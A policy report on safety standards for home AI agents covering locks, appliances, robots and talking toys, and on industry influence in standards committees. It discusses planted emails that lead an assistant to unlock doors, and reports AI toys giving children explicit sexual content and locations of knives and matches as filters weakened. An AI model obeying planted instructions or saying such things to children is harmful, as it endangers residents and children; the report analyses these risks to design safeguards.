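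Relying on the model is risky because it might be the part that has failed, so David C recommends limits in ordinary software. A second model that checks the first might be fooled as well. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, warns of a "crisis of review" because agents can't be trusted to check their own behaviour or that of other agents. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42's project on functional safety includes using non-AI safety functions to protect equipment that an AI controls. A lock that waits for a resident's approval applies the same idea to security.

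Let *a* be the share of planted emails that make the assistant try to unlock the door, and *b* the share of those attempts that the lock allows. The share of planted emails that get the door unlocked is then *a* × *b*. A better model reduces *a*, and a device requirement reduces *b*.

The lowest and highest success rates in the competition, 0.5% and 8.5%, give rough values for *a*. If an attacker sends 1,000 emails to different homes and the locks don't require confirmation, *b* is 1, so the strongest model opens 5 doors and the weakest opens 85. If every lock asks a resident, and residents wrongly approve one request in 20, the strongest model opens an average of one door per four campaigns of this size, and the weakest opens about four doors per campaign. The weakest model with confirmation therefore opens slightly fewer doors than the strongest model without it.

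That result depends heavily on the residents. If they wrongly approve more than about 6% of requests (0.5 divided by 8.5), the strongest model without confirmation opens fewer doors than the weakest model with it. At 50%, the weakest model opens more than 42 doors despite the confirmations. The two shares may also not be independent, since a compromised assistant could mislead the resident unless the lock writes the confirmation message. Real attackers will differ from the competition's participants, so the figures only illustrate how the two safeguards combine.

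In the experiment with the cat in the microwave, *b* is close to 1 whatever the device standard requires, because the appliance cannot detect the cat unless its maker adds a sensor. Nearly all the improvement has to come from the model, or from the maker's decision not to connect the agent to the appliance.

### Which properties belong to whom

Whichever model it uses, the device maker can provide limited permissions, confirmations, an off switch, a safe state and revocable access without the supplier's cooperation, so a standard can hold it fully responsible for them. The same is true of logging, except for recording the source of each instruction.

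Opponents of device standards are right that a device can't make a model resist prompt injection, report honestly, avoid pursuing unwanted goals, or use good judgement in situations like the one with the cat. A device can reduce the harm when the model falls short, for example by showing the resident the lock's own record instead of the assistant's summary. But most of the responsibility for these problems belongs to the model's supplier, and a standard for speakers binds the supplier only through contracts.

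Makers of ordinary goods often buy parts they can't fully inspect and rely on a certificate for the part. AI models could be certified too. In October 2024, SC 42 approved a joint group to write guidance for people who design certification schemes for AI systems, according to resolutions posted by BIS, India's national standards body. A model's certificate would have to name the version tested and the tasks and attacks used in the tests, and the speaker maker would have to show that its product uses the model in much the same way as it was tested.

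Neither the speaker maker nor the model supplier wholly owns the shopping account. Orders can bypass the devices in the home, so the assistant's cloud software, the retailer or the bank has to enforce any spending limit. The speaker maker can enforce the limit if it runs that software. If the model supplier runs it as part of a complete assistant that the maker only installs, the supplier should have the duty instead.

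A speaker maker that rents its model is still partly responsible for how the model behaves. The maker chooses the supplier, decides which tools and messages the model can access, and often writes the standing instructions sent with each request. Chang and colleagues used such an instruction, the reminder about living beings, to lower the harm rate without changing the models. EN 304 223 requires Developers to keep an audit trail that covers how they manage these instructions, and recommends logging changes to them.

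## Product safety standards for appliances, home robots and toys

Standards for household appliances require a machine to stay safe even when something goes wrong, whereas standards for security and for AI systems mostly try to prevent bad commands. The appliance approach, called functional safety, suits AI agents because nobody has to predict how an agent will fail.

### How an oven stays safe

Suppose a resident asks the assistant to heat the oven to 180°C. The assistant sends the setting, and the oven's control software switches the heating element on and off to hold that temperature. Then the temperature sensor breaks and keeps reporting 20°C, so the software leaves the element on. A separate thermal cut-out, with its own sensor, disconnects the element when the oven passes a fixed limit. The oven then cools down to its safe state.

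The international IEC 60335 standards set safety requirements for household appliances, with a general Part 1 and a separate Part 2 for each type of appliance. The IEC 60730 standards cover the automatic controls inside these appliances, such as thermostats and cut-outs. IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2022) includes functional safety in its scope.

Both families of standards grade software by the harm its failure could cause. *Functional Safety Solutions for Home Appliances (IEC/UL 60730)*, a guide from the chip maker Renesas, gives examples of the three software classes.

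| Class | Role of the software | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Safety doesn't depend on it | Timers, room thermostats, lighting controllers |
| B | Prevents unsafe operation | Thermal cut-off, washing machine door lock |
| C | Prevents special hazards | Automatic burner control, thermal cut-off for sealed equipment |

In an earlier edition of the appliance standard, IEC (2001) described how to check that the maker has chosen the right software class. The tester assumes that the function fails and works out whether this could cause a dangerous malfunction, electric shock, fire or mechanical hazard. If a software failure alone would cause a hazard, the software belongs in Class C. After a software change, the tester repeats the relevant tests only if the change could affect results involving the protective circuits. Under a rule like this, a company could replace the AI model behind an oven's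 assistant every two months without having the oven retested, as long as the model can't affect the cut-out.

### A protective layer around the agent

The agent does much the same job as a timer, which is in Class A. It may choose a bad temperature, but the cut-out works the same way regardless. A maker that used the model to decide when the oven was too hot would move the model into a higher class and have to show a tester how a language model behaves when it fails. That would be so difficult that makers have a strong commercial reason to keep the model out of protective functions.

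The protective layer must be separate from the agent, with its own sensor and its own way to cut the power, and the agent must have no means of changing the limit. A cut-out offers little protection if its limit is in a settings menu that the agent can open.

An agent could also trigger the cut-out too often. Engineers can estimate the rate of dangerous events by multiplying how often a protective function is needed by the chance that it fails each time. Suppose an oven's cut-out fails once in 10,000 times, and ordinary faults trigger it once every ten years. A million of these ovens would then have about 10 dangerous events a year. If an agent controlled the heating element directly and triggered each cut-out once a week, they would have about 5,200. One remedy is for the oven's ordinary software to reject any setting above the maker's maximum, leaving the cut-out as a last resort.

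The IEC began addressing remote commands long before AI agents could send them. IEC (2006) added a definition of remote operation to the appliance standard, and *Automatic electrical controls* (IEC, 2013) added requirements for remotely operated functions to the controls standard. IEC (2020) then added Annex U to the appliance standard to address unauthorised access and failed transmissions over public networks.

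According to UL, a US safety-testing company, Annex U doesn't allow an appliance's safe operation to depend on remote communication. Makers must also keep the software that handles the public network separate from the appliance's other software, and the controls on the appliance must always take priority over remote ones. So a resident who turns the oven off at the dial overrides the assistant, whichever model it uses. This is close to the off switch that embedded agents need, but it works for only one appliance and only for someone who is next to it.

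GlobalSpec's *Automatic electrical controls* (2023) explains that the controls standard doesn't address the integrity of signals to networked devices unless someone has evaluated those signals as part of the control system. An oven with a certified cut-out could therefore still signal to the assistant that it is off when it is on.

Both standards are in force, though Europe is adopting the newer appliance rules slowly. The IEC released *Amendment 1* (2025) to the 2020 edition of the appliance standard in October 2025. The European version of that edition dates from 2023, but a draft amendment to it, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2025), sets no date for withdrawing the older edition until committees have updated all the Part 2s. Some oven makers may therefore not have to meet Annex U yet. The European version of the controls standard's 2022 edition came out in October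 2024, according to IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2024).

### Harms with no safe state

An oven's thermal cut-out works because a cheap sensor can detect overheating, a cold oven is safer than an overheating one, and an oven heats slowly enough for the cut-out to act in time. Many other actions an AI agent can take lack these advantages.

| What goes wrong | What a simple sensor can measure | Safe state |
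|---|---|---|
| The oven overheats | Temperature | Element off |
| A robot arm presses against someone | Force | Arm stopped or withdrawn |
| The assistant buys the wrong thing | Nothing useful | None after payment, though the shop may give a refund |
| The assistant emails a medical letter to a stranger | Nothing useful | None |
| The assistant gives dangerous advice | Nothing useful | None once someone has heard it |

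A £500 payment looks the same whether or not the resident wanted the item, and switching the assistant off won't undo the sharing of a private letter. Safeguards against bad purchases and disclosures therefore have to act beforehand, as permissions and confirmations do. Permissions and confirmations are little use against bad advice, because nobody will approve an assistant's answers sentence by sentence. Staying silent isn't always safe either. For example, if a child says she has swallowed a battery, the assistant should tell her to get an adult at once.

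The protective layer doesn't even cover every danger from heat. For example, the cut-out won't trip when a plastic tray is left in the oven at 200°C, because that is a normal cooking temperature.

### Robots and the cat

A robot can measure its own speed and the force it applies, so its maker can limit both without relying on the AI model. The main international standard for household robots is ISO 13482. ISO's *Robotics*, the catalogue entry for the standard's revision, says the requirements account for the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. The revision also adds information on functional safety.

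In North America, UL 3300, *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2024), covers a product's robotic functions and applies alongside the standard for its other functions. *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces*, from the standard's publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, explains that a robot must not endanger people or its surroundings in normal use or foreseeable misuse. The required safeguards cover matters such as how the robot moves, how it handles things and who uses it.

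A limit on force might have helped the cat in the microwave experiment by stopping the arm when the door met more resistance than usual. Such a limit would work with any model, and a laboratory could test it with a padded block and a force gauge. But the arm would stop only after the door touched the cat. A force limit also does nothing about what a robot carries, such as a metal bowl it puts in the microwave or a knife it hands to a toddler.

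The robot can stop before the door touches the cat only if it recognises the cat in a camera image, which usually takes AI. ISO/IEC's Technical Report 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), covers both ordinary safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment and AI inside the safety function itself, which would include a camera-based cat detector. But it describes methods and risks without setting requirements, so a laboratory can't certify a robot against it.

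Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should change that, because its first part will contain requirements. According to BSI, the document will also include details on machine learning and general advice on how security threats can affect safety. That advice could matter if someone shows the robot's camera a misleading picture. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists the project as registered in May 2024, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* still listed it as a project in May 2026.

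Robot standards have taken years too. In May 2021 a UL task group spent two days reviewing a list of robots to decide which ones UL 3300 should cover. Two staff members from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission attended, according to the *CPSC Staff Meeting Log* (Dayal, 2021). UL published the standard three years later, and the latest version on sale dates from April 2025.

The current edition of ISO 13482 dates from 2014. National bodies voted on a draft revision between August and November 2024, according to the cover of ISO's *Robotics* (2024). ISO registered the final text for approval in July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. The same committee is writing ISO 25874, on safety requirements common to service and industrial robots, which ISO listed as a working draft in April 2026.

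### Toys that talk

Toy safety rules work best for hazards that a laboratory can measure. In the United States, a children's toy may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead and at most 0.1% of any of eight phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*). Two laboratories that test the same teddy bear for lead should agree, but they might not agree on whether a talking teddy bear's conversation is safe.

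Murray and colleagues at the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund bought four AI toys in 2025. They could fully test only three, because the fourth couldn't keep an internet connection. They asked the toys about dangerous objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They also examined privacy, parental controls and features that encourage children to keep playing.

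In short exchanges, the toys mostly dodged questions about sex, drugs and violence or referred the child to an adult. They differed more on whether they would say where to find dangerous objects. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket, did so only for plastic bags, while Miko 3, a small robot, also gave likely places for matches. FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, also said where to find knives and pills. In long conversations, Kumma discussed sex in explicit detail and raised new sexual topics itself. In August of that year, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges.

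A day after PIRG published these results, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, which then temporarily took its Kumma bear off sale. By December the bear was back on sale and no longer taught children to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI acted far faster than a standards committee could, but only after bad publicity. According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, major AI companies required only an email address and a credit card from toy developers. PIRG's researchers built chatbots for AI teddy bears in 15 minutes.

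PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, and this time Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Two others, the GoLabs AI Panda and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, talked explicitly about sex and gave directions to hazardous objects around the house, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Their filters weakened as the conversations went on. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. The bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, had also given explicit answers the year before, and the company then promised a "rigorous and detailed" review.

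NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* covers December 2025 tests of five toys, some of which also repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points. In January, Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) rated the risk from such toys "Unacceptable" after tests of three models with accounts set to ages 6 to 13. One reason was that the toys' design encourages emotional attachment. Miko 3 had told one of PIRG's researchers that it would feel "very sad" if the researcher went away.

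These tests show what the toys can say, but not how often a child would hear it. The samples are small, and PIRG's researchers deliberately pressed the toys on difficult subjects. Murray and colleagues say that a child would be unlikely to ask about sex the way the researchers did, and that a toy may answer the same question differently each time. But families can't easily find out for themselves. Murray points out in ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns* that people notice a broken toy right away but may not notice a bad conversation.

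UL 3300 excludes robots that their makers identify as toys and intend only for children's play. UL leaves those to two toy standards, UL 696 and ASTM F963. A learning robot might fall under UL 3300 if its maker doesn't call it a toy, but the standard's limits on movement wouldn't affect what the robot says.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers, according to Murray and colleagues. California's governor signed a much stricter measure a year later. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) bans the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots for children under 16 until January 2031. toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) gives 1 January as the ban's start date. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026)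 describes enforcement rules that let an injured person sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts voice assistants in stand-alone speakers if they don't sustain such a relationship and are unlikely to provoke emotional responses. A speaker that can unlock the front door could therefore remain legal even if children talk to it every day.

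In Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, the law's author calls the moratorium on toys with companion chatbots a pause to allow time "to get these protections right". Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objects that a ban applies equally to toys with good filters and toys with none, so makers have no incentive to compete on safety. It prefers California's usual method of identifying specific hazards and setting standards for them.

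Retailers can also act without waiting for a standard. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to withdraw two of the tested toys, according to toynews-online.biz. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for children under 16 until independent tests show they are safe. Neither company agreed in the replies Daily Voice quotes.

Both Reason's proposal and the request to Amazon and eBay depend on a good test, which would be demanding but feasible. Testers could hold hour-long conversations from a large set of scripts, including some that approach forbidden subjects gradually. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations fail, they would need about 3,000 without a failure, which would take five days with 25 toys running continuously. Somebody would have to decide which answers count as failures. The result would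 also apply only to the AI model tested, and Kumma's owners could switch to another model on a web page.

Rules for the device, such as a limit on memory, could reduce the danger more cheaply. The Miko 3 robot remembered little or nothing between prompts, so conversations had few chances to escalate, although it still said where to find matches. A tester can check a memory limit by telling the toy a favourite colour and then asking for it, as one of PIRG's researchers did.

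A stricter rule could limit toys for the youngest children to lines written in advance by people. Mattel's Hello Barbie, a talking doll from 2015, selected its replies from thousands of such lines, and a laboratory could have read them all. Mattel later withdrew the doll after a backlash over hacking and privacy, problems that a list of approved lines does not prevent.

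## Industry influence and capture in standards committees

Companies that sell locks and AI assistants would help write any rule that requires a resident's approval before a lock acts on an assistant's command. They know the products best, but they would also bear the cost of the rule. The second premise, that committees would adopt safety requirements strong enough to be useful, therefore depends on how much those companies can weaken the text.

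Capture is a lasting shift of a standard away from its declared public purpose and towards the interests of the firms that write it. The European Commission's law-making guidelines address a similar problem by telling officials to consult widely so that "specific constituencies" can't skew the conclusions, as Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues note in *By invitation only* (2026), a Transparency International report on EU lobbying.

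Much of what looks like capture in a committee has another explanation. If a lock engineer says that a two-second cut-off would drain the battery in a month, and measurements confirm it, the committee has good reason to relax the limit. If lock makers accept the confirmation rule in return for an extra year to redesign their products, they have made a compromise that keeps the rule in place. A committee with a majority of company experts may also vote for a strict rule, perhaps because most of their companies already meet it and cheaper rivals don't. Capture can also make a standard too demanding, for example if large firms insist on a costly certificate that adds little safety but keeps small firms out.

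### Six routes

The most visible way for a company to gain influence is to fill committee seats. It can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, and so take part in several delegations. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an anonymous expert who heard people from seven countries express similar opinions and then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Companies can also add voices through consultants, who don't have to declare publicly who pays them. IEEE can limit such a bloc to a single vote, but CEN and CENELEC count votes by country, so the tally doesn't show whether one company helped to shape seven of them.

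A company can also get the outcome it wants before drafting starts, because a new ISO/IEC project needs several national bodies to commit experts. A proposal on household agents could fail simply because nobody offers the staff. Once a project opens, the first text matters a great deal. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the European work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that submits its internal policy can shape the standard from the start.

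Committees sometimes stop taking new proposals for reasons other than industry influence. In September 2025 the board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's technical work postponed all new proposals for JTC 21, their joint AI committee, unless they were directly linked to the European Commission's request for standards. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), co-produced by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reports that the pause was to last until the committee had dealt with the comments on the requested standards. The board wanted to finish late work, but the pause would probably have delayed a proposal on home assistants too.

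Companies may also accept a standard but push for it to regulate process rather than outcomes. A duty to "assess the risk of planted instructions" is cheaper to meet than a ban on opening the door in response to them. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders prefer best practice to enforceable requirements, and that focusing on process makes outcomes harder to enforce.

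The best-documented example is ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI. According to an anonymous expert who worked on both committees, large US technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality management standard for the EU AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject. The push failed, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable, partly because it deals with risks to an organisation rather than the risks to people's health, safety and rights that the Act covers.

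Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that such delays were deliberate, though they offered no proof. Delaying a standard is a separate way for companies to exert influence, because they can carry on as before until it exists.

A fifth route is to take the work to a friendlier body. Companies that dislike a European draft can press for an international standard, which Europe may then adopt. Public authorities also choose between bodies. The Commission left ETSI out of its request for AI Act standards, reportedly because it thought US and Chinese companies had come to dominate it. ETSI is now writing the security standard for home assistants, although only national bodies from the European Economic Area vote on the final text.

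Patents are the last route to industry influence. Suppose one firm has patented a way for a lock to send an approval request to a phone. It would earn royalties from a rule that requires its method, which would give its rivals a reason to oppose any confirmation requirement. Many standards bodies ask patent owners to promise licences on fair and reasonable terms, but firms can argue for years about what is fair. Drafters can avoid much of the problem by specifying only that the bolt must stay shut until a resident approves, and letting manufacturers choose the method.

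### Choosing a judge

In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole model how a company chooses a standards body to assess its technology when customers can't judge the quality themselves. In their model, a body that favours the company will approve almost anything, so its approval persuades few customers. Approval from a strict body is more persuasive but harder to get. The company does best with the friendliest body whose approval will still convince its customers.

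A simplified version shows the logic. Suppose the quality of home assistants is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a body approves any product of quality *t* or higher. A buyer who sees the body's mark then expects an average quality of (1 + *t*)/2. If buyers insist on an expected quality of at least *u*, the company needs a body with

*t* ≥ 2*u* − 1

Buyers content with 0.5 would buy the assistant with no mark. Buyers who want 0.6 will accept the mark of a body with a threshold of only 0.2, but if they want 0.9, the company must go to a body with a threshold of 0.8.

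In this model, only buyers put pressure on companies. A household notices within minutes if a lock won't connect to its speaker, so companies need a mark that reliably shows the two will connect. Few households will ask whether an email could open the door, so companies can use a lenient body to certify security against this. Lerner and Tirole also conclude that a company with a weaker technology has to choose a stricter body or offer users more, such as cheaper licences. A company with a famous brand can choose a more lenient body.

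The model fits voluntary standards best. If a law makes one standard the easiest way to sell a product, a company can't take the finished product to another body, but it can still shop around earlier, while the bodies are deciding whose text to start from.

### Consensus as a waiting contest

Joseph Farrell and Timothy Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2012), model a committee as a war of attrition. Each side backs its own proposal and won't compromise or pay the other to withdraw, so the committee waits until one side gives up. Waiting helps select the better proposal, because each side knows more than the others about the quality of its own, and the side with the better one tends to hold out longer. But the harm from delay can outweigh the benefit of a better choice, and then the committee would do better to pick one at random immediately. Farrell and Simcoe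 show that a neutral party with the power to break deadlocks can improve on both methods, even if it doesn't know which proposal is better.

In the textbook form of this contest, two firms each gain *V* if the rival gives up first, and each loses *c* for every month of waiting. If a firm's rival gives up at a rate of λ per month, another month of waiting is worth λ*V*. The contest is in balance when that equals *c*, so each firm gives up at a rate of *c*/*V*, and the average wait until one of them does is

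*V* / (2*c*)

With £12 million at stake and a cost of £1 million a month, the average wait is six months. If the stakes double, so does the wait. Rules that make winning less valuable, such as a duty to license patents cheaply, shorten the wait.

A dispute over a safety rule can be much more lopsided. If a company sells an assistant that never asks for confirmation, it may save money every month the rule is late. Its cost of delay, *c*, is then zero or negative, so it has no reason to give up, however weak its arguments. An opposing consumer group pays for every meeting. Waiting no longer favours the better proposal, and the rule depends on somebody who can end the contest. Under the ISO/IEC directives, the committee's leadership can do this to some extent by recording a sustained objection and carrying on.

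The Internet Engineering Task Force writes many of the standards that run the internet. Its output slowed between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a big business. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Simcoe traced the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from each standard. He compared documents on their way to becoming standards with the organisation's purely informational ones, and examined how heavily companies were involved in each working group.

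His evidence is about compatibility, and slow work doesn't prove capture, since rival companies may be blocking each other. Still, the evidence suggests that a committee will find it harder to agree on rules for household agents once a lot of money depends on those rules. The best time to write a confirmation rule is probably before many products rely on acting without confirmation.

### Counting the members of JTC 21

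JTC 21's drafts for the AI Act usually won't apply to home assistants, but the committee is a useful place to look for companies filling seats because its membership has received unusually close scrutiny. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory published a count of 143 people who appeared to be involved in the committee.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
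| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others, not broken down | 29 | 20% |

The committee doesn't publish its membership, so the researchers searched LinkedIn for versions of the name "JTC21". They included people who claimed to be members and people whom others clearly described as taking part, and added a few from sources such as conference profiles. They couldn't confirm every membership.

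Of the 143 people found, 55% work for companies or consultancies. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, including all 143, the count missed 57, and companies and consultancies could hold anywhere from 39% of the seats, if none of the missing people worked for them, to 68%, if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think that one group advertises its membership more than another. That may be right, but consultants looking for clients have an obvious reason to advertise their membership.

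The claim that "Big Tech" dominates the committee rests mostly on interviews, because the count supports it less than the campaigners' headlines suggest. About 13 of the 54 company representatives, or nearly a quarter, came from US corporations, as many as came from civil society. They included four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM. Huawei also had four. More than half of the company representatives were European, and most European firms had only one representative.

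A year later, the European Commission said that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee, citing a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. In January 2025, the Commission had accepted that industry was in the majority. The questionnaire results may not conflict with the campaigners' table, because someone counted as an independent expert in the questionnaire could be counted as a consultant in the table. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission doesn't say how many members replied.

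Neither count shows who writes the standards. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five do the writing. Five diligent company engineers or academics could therefore shape a text even if their group were a small minority of the committee.

National bodies hold the votes, and companies are well represented on their committees too. Companies supply 56% of the experts on the French AI committee, 50% on the British one and 58% on the Dutch one, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Microsoft employees regularly head the German, British and Irish delegations. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed, so they can't simply vote as their employer would like. They may have more influence while the committee works out that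 position.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so the complaint was about the Commission's supervision of them. The campaigners wanted the Commission to improve the balance of interests and to ensure that experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, minutes and working documents were made public.

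The campaigners based their argument on the special status of harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The EU's highest court has ruled that these standards form part of EU law. The campaigners argued that if private committees write law, the public should be able to see who is writing it.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions. The Commission had told the campaigners that it wasn't responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the court's rulings, which require the Commission to monitor the work in detail. She also asked to inspect a list of the members and their affiliations.

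The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, accepting the duty to monitor and describing how it does so. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the committee's drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

The Commission conceded less on openness. It argued that drafts and minutes aren't law, because a standard has legal effect only once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that such a rule would exclude companies that make AI systems, and the committee would lose their expertise.

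That is a good argument against excluding companies, but not against naming them. An engineer from a speaker maker can contribute just as much with the employer's name on a public list. The Commission also said the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission was therefore vouching for the committee's balance without a record of whom the members worked for.

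Anjinho thought the question of openness was still unresolved. In April she asked for a meeting about agendas, minutes and membership, and about the Commission's legal means of demanding more from the standards bodies, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the bodies accountable, reviews their standards meaningfully before approving them, and is working to bring in more of civil society. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions.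 Two days later, her office announced the result under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Commission is free to ignore the suggestions, and even a finding against it may give a complainant only part of what they want. Kergueno and colleagues report that an Ombudsman's finding of maladministration led the Commission to revise its law-making guidelines, but that the revised guidelines let a single commissioner grant exemptions from consultation.

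The decision clears the Commission's supervision but doesn't settle whether companies have captured any of JTC 21's standards, because Anjinho judged the Commission's conduct, not whose amendments went into the drafts.

### The Alliance's board

The Ombudsman could not investigate a similar complaint about Matter, because the Connectivity Standards Alliance, which develops the standard, is a private association.

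Its members pay more for more influence, up to a seat on the board. Only 35 of the more than 900 members (under 4%) have board seats. A small lock maker that joins only to certify its products has no part in writing the rules those products must meet. Consumer groups have no automatic right to vote.

The companies on the board have different interests. Amazon, Apple and Google run platforms with assistants, and a confirmation step would make those assistants a little less convenient. ADT, which joined the board in 2026, sells home security and would suffer if strangers could open its customers' doors by email. Even if lock makers and platforms both supported a confirmation rule, they might disagree about which of them should build the confirmation step.

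The Alliance is close to the friendly body in Lerner and Tirole's model, and its mark mainly has to persuade buyers that products work together. It could still adopt a strong safety rule, most likely after a burglary made the news and retailers and buyers started asking for one. Without that pressure, no voting member is responsible for asking for such a rule.

### The case for industry's seats, and the safeguards

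The Commission defends industry's majority as "a functional feature" of the system, because standards are highly technical and companies are the ones who have to use them. This is largely true for device requirements. A committee without lock engineers might require a confirmation step that fails whenever the home's internet connection does, or forget that people need to get out in a fire. Companies that helped to write a test are also more likely to run it properly. These benefits don't depend on keeping the companies' identities secret.

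EU law tries to balance industry's influence by supporting four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests. They can take part in the technical work but cannot vote on the standards. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman lists their average annual grants.

| Organisation | Represents | EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million |
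| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The total of about €4.2 million has to cover every subject of European standards, from toys to AI. The consumer organisation still has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. The small-business organisation leads the group responsible for risk and quality management, although small AI companies have their own commercial interests. ECOS seems mainly to observe.

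The grants clearly help these organisations attend meetings, but their effect on the text of the standards is harder to see. The Commission admits that long procedures, high costs and a shortage of skills still hold these organisations back. A non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. Taking part in international work is even harder. When SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, met in Sydney in October 2025, nobody who writes for ETUC's newsletter could attend in person. A company that loses an argument at the European level may therefore face less opposition at the international level.

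Attempts to speed up standards work can make participation harder. In October 2025 the board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's technical work asked JTC 21 to set up small groups of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. It also allowed a draft that passed its public enquiry to be published without the usual final vote. These measures could end a contest over who can wait longest, which helps if somebody is gaining from the delay, but they also leave less time for people who can't work on standards every week. ETUC reports that some experts objected, and that the committee's chair wrote a plan to take their concerns into account.

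The Commission's review has the best record of the three safeguards. Despite the companies' efforts, it kept ISO/IEC 42001 from becoming the route to compliance with the AI Act's quality management rules. Under its checklist, tests should be reproducible and requirements should cover a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources, which directly counters the preference for process duties. After a standard is cited, national governments and the European Parliament can also object to it.

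Officials reviewing a standard can only compare it with the law behind it. If the law doesn't say that an assistant must ask before unlocking a door, they can't reject a standard for omitting that requirement. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, proposes in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that laws be specific enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation. It also wants the Commission to be able to require that a standard be drafted only within the European system, which would keep companies from taking the work to a friendlier body elsewhere.

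### What would prove capture

To prove capture, someone would have to compare successive drafts of a standard and find out who proposed each change. Suppose the first draft says a lock "shall" stay shut until a resident approves an agent's command, the second says it "should", and the third only requires the maker to "consider" whether confirmation is appropriate. Each change weakens the rule, but the drafts alone don't show why it was made.

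To distinguish capture from expertise or bargaining, a researcher would start with the purpose stated in the law or in the request for the standard. Engineers who didn't know who had proposed each change to the draft would judge whether it made the standard stronger, weaker or neither in relation to that purpose. The researcher would then identify who proposed each change, their employers and any clients, and read the reasons they gave. Suppose a committee weakened a requirement in a standard for electronic locks. If tests had shown that the original version trapped people during power cuts, the change was probably the result of expertise. If lock makers had accepted a stricter rule on logs in exchange, it was a bargain. Capture would be the likely explanation if companies repeatedly weakened the text with poor reasons or none, the committee rejected better-supported proposals from others,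 and the weaker wording remained in the next edition.

Comment acceptance rates alone wouldn't be enough to measure industry influence. A committee might accept 60% of companies' comments and 20% of consumer groups' because the companies wrote better ones. A researcher would also need a list of proposals that never became projects, since acceptance rates don't measure a company's success in keeping a subject off the agenda.

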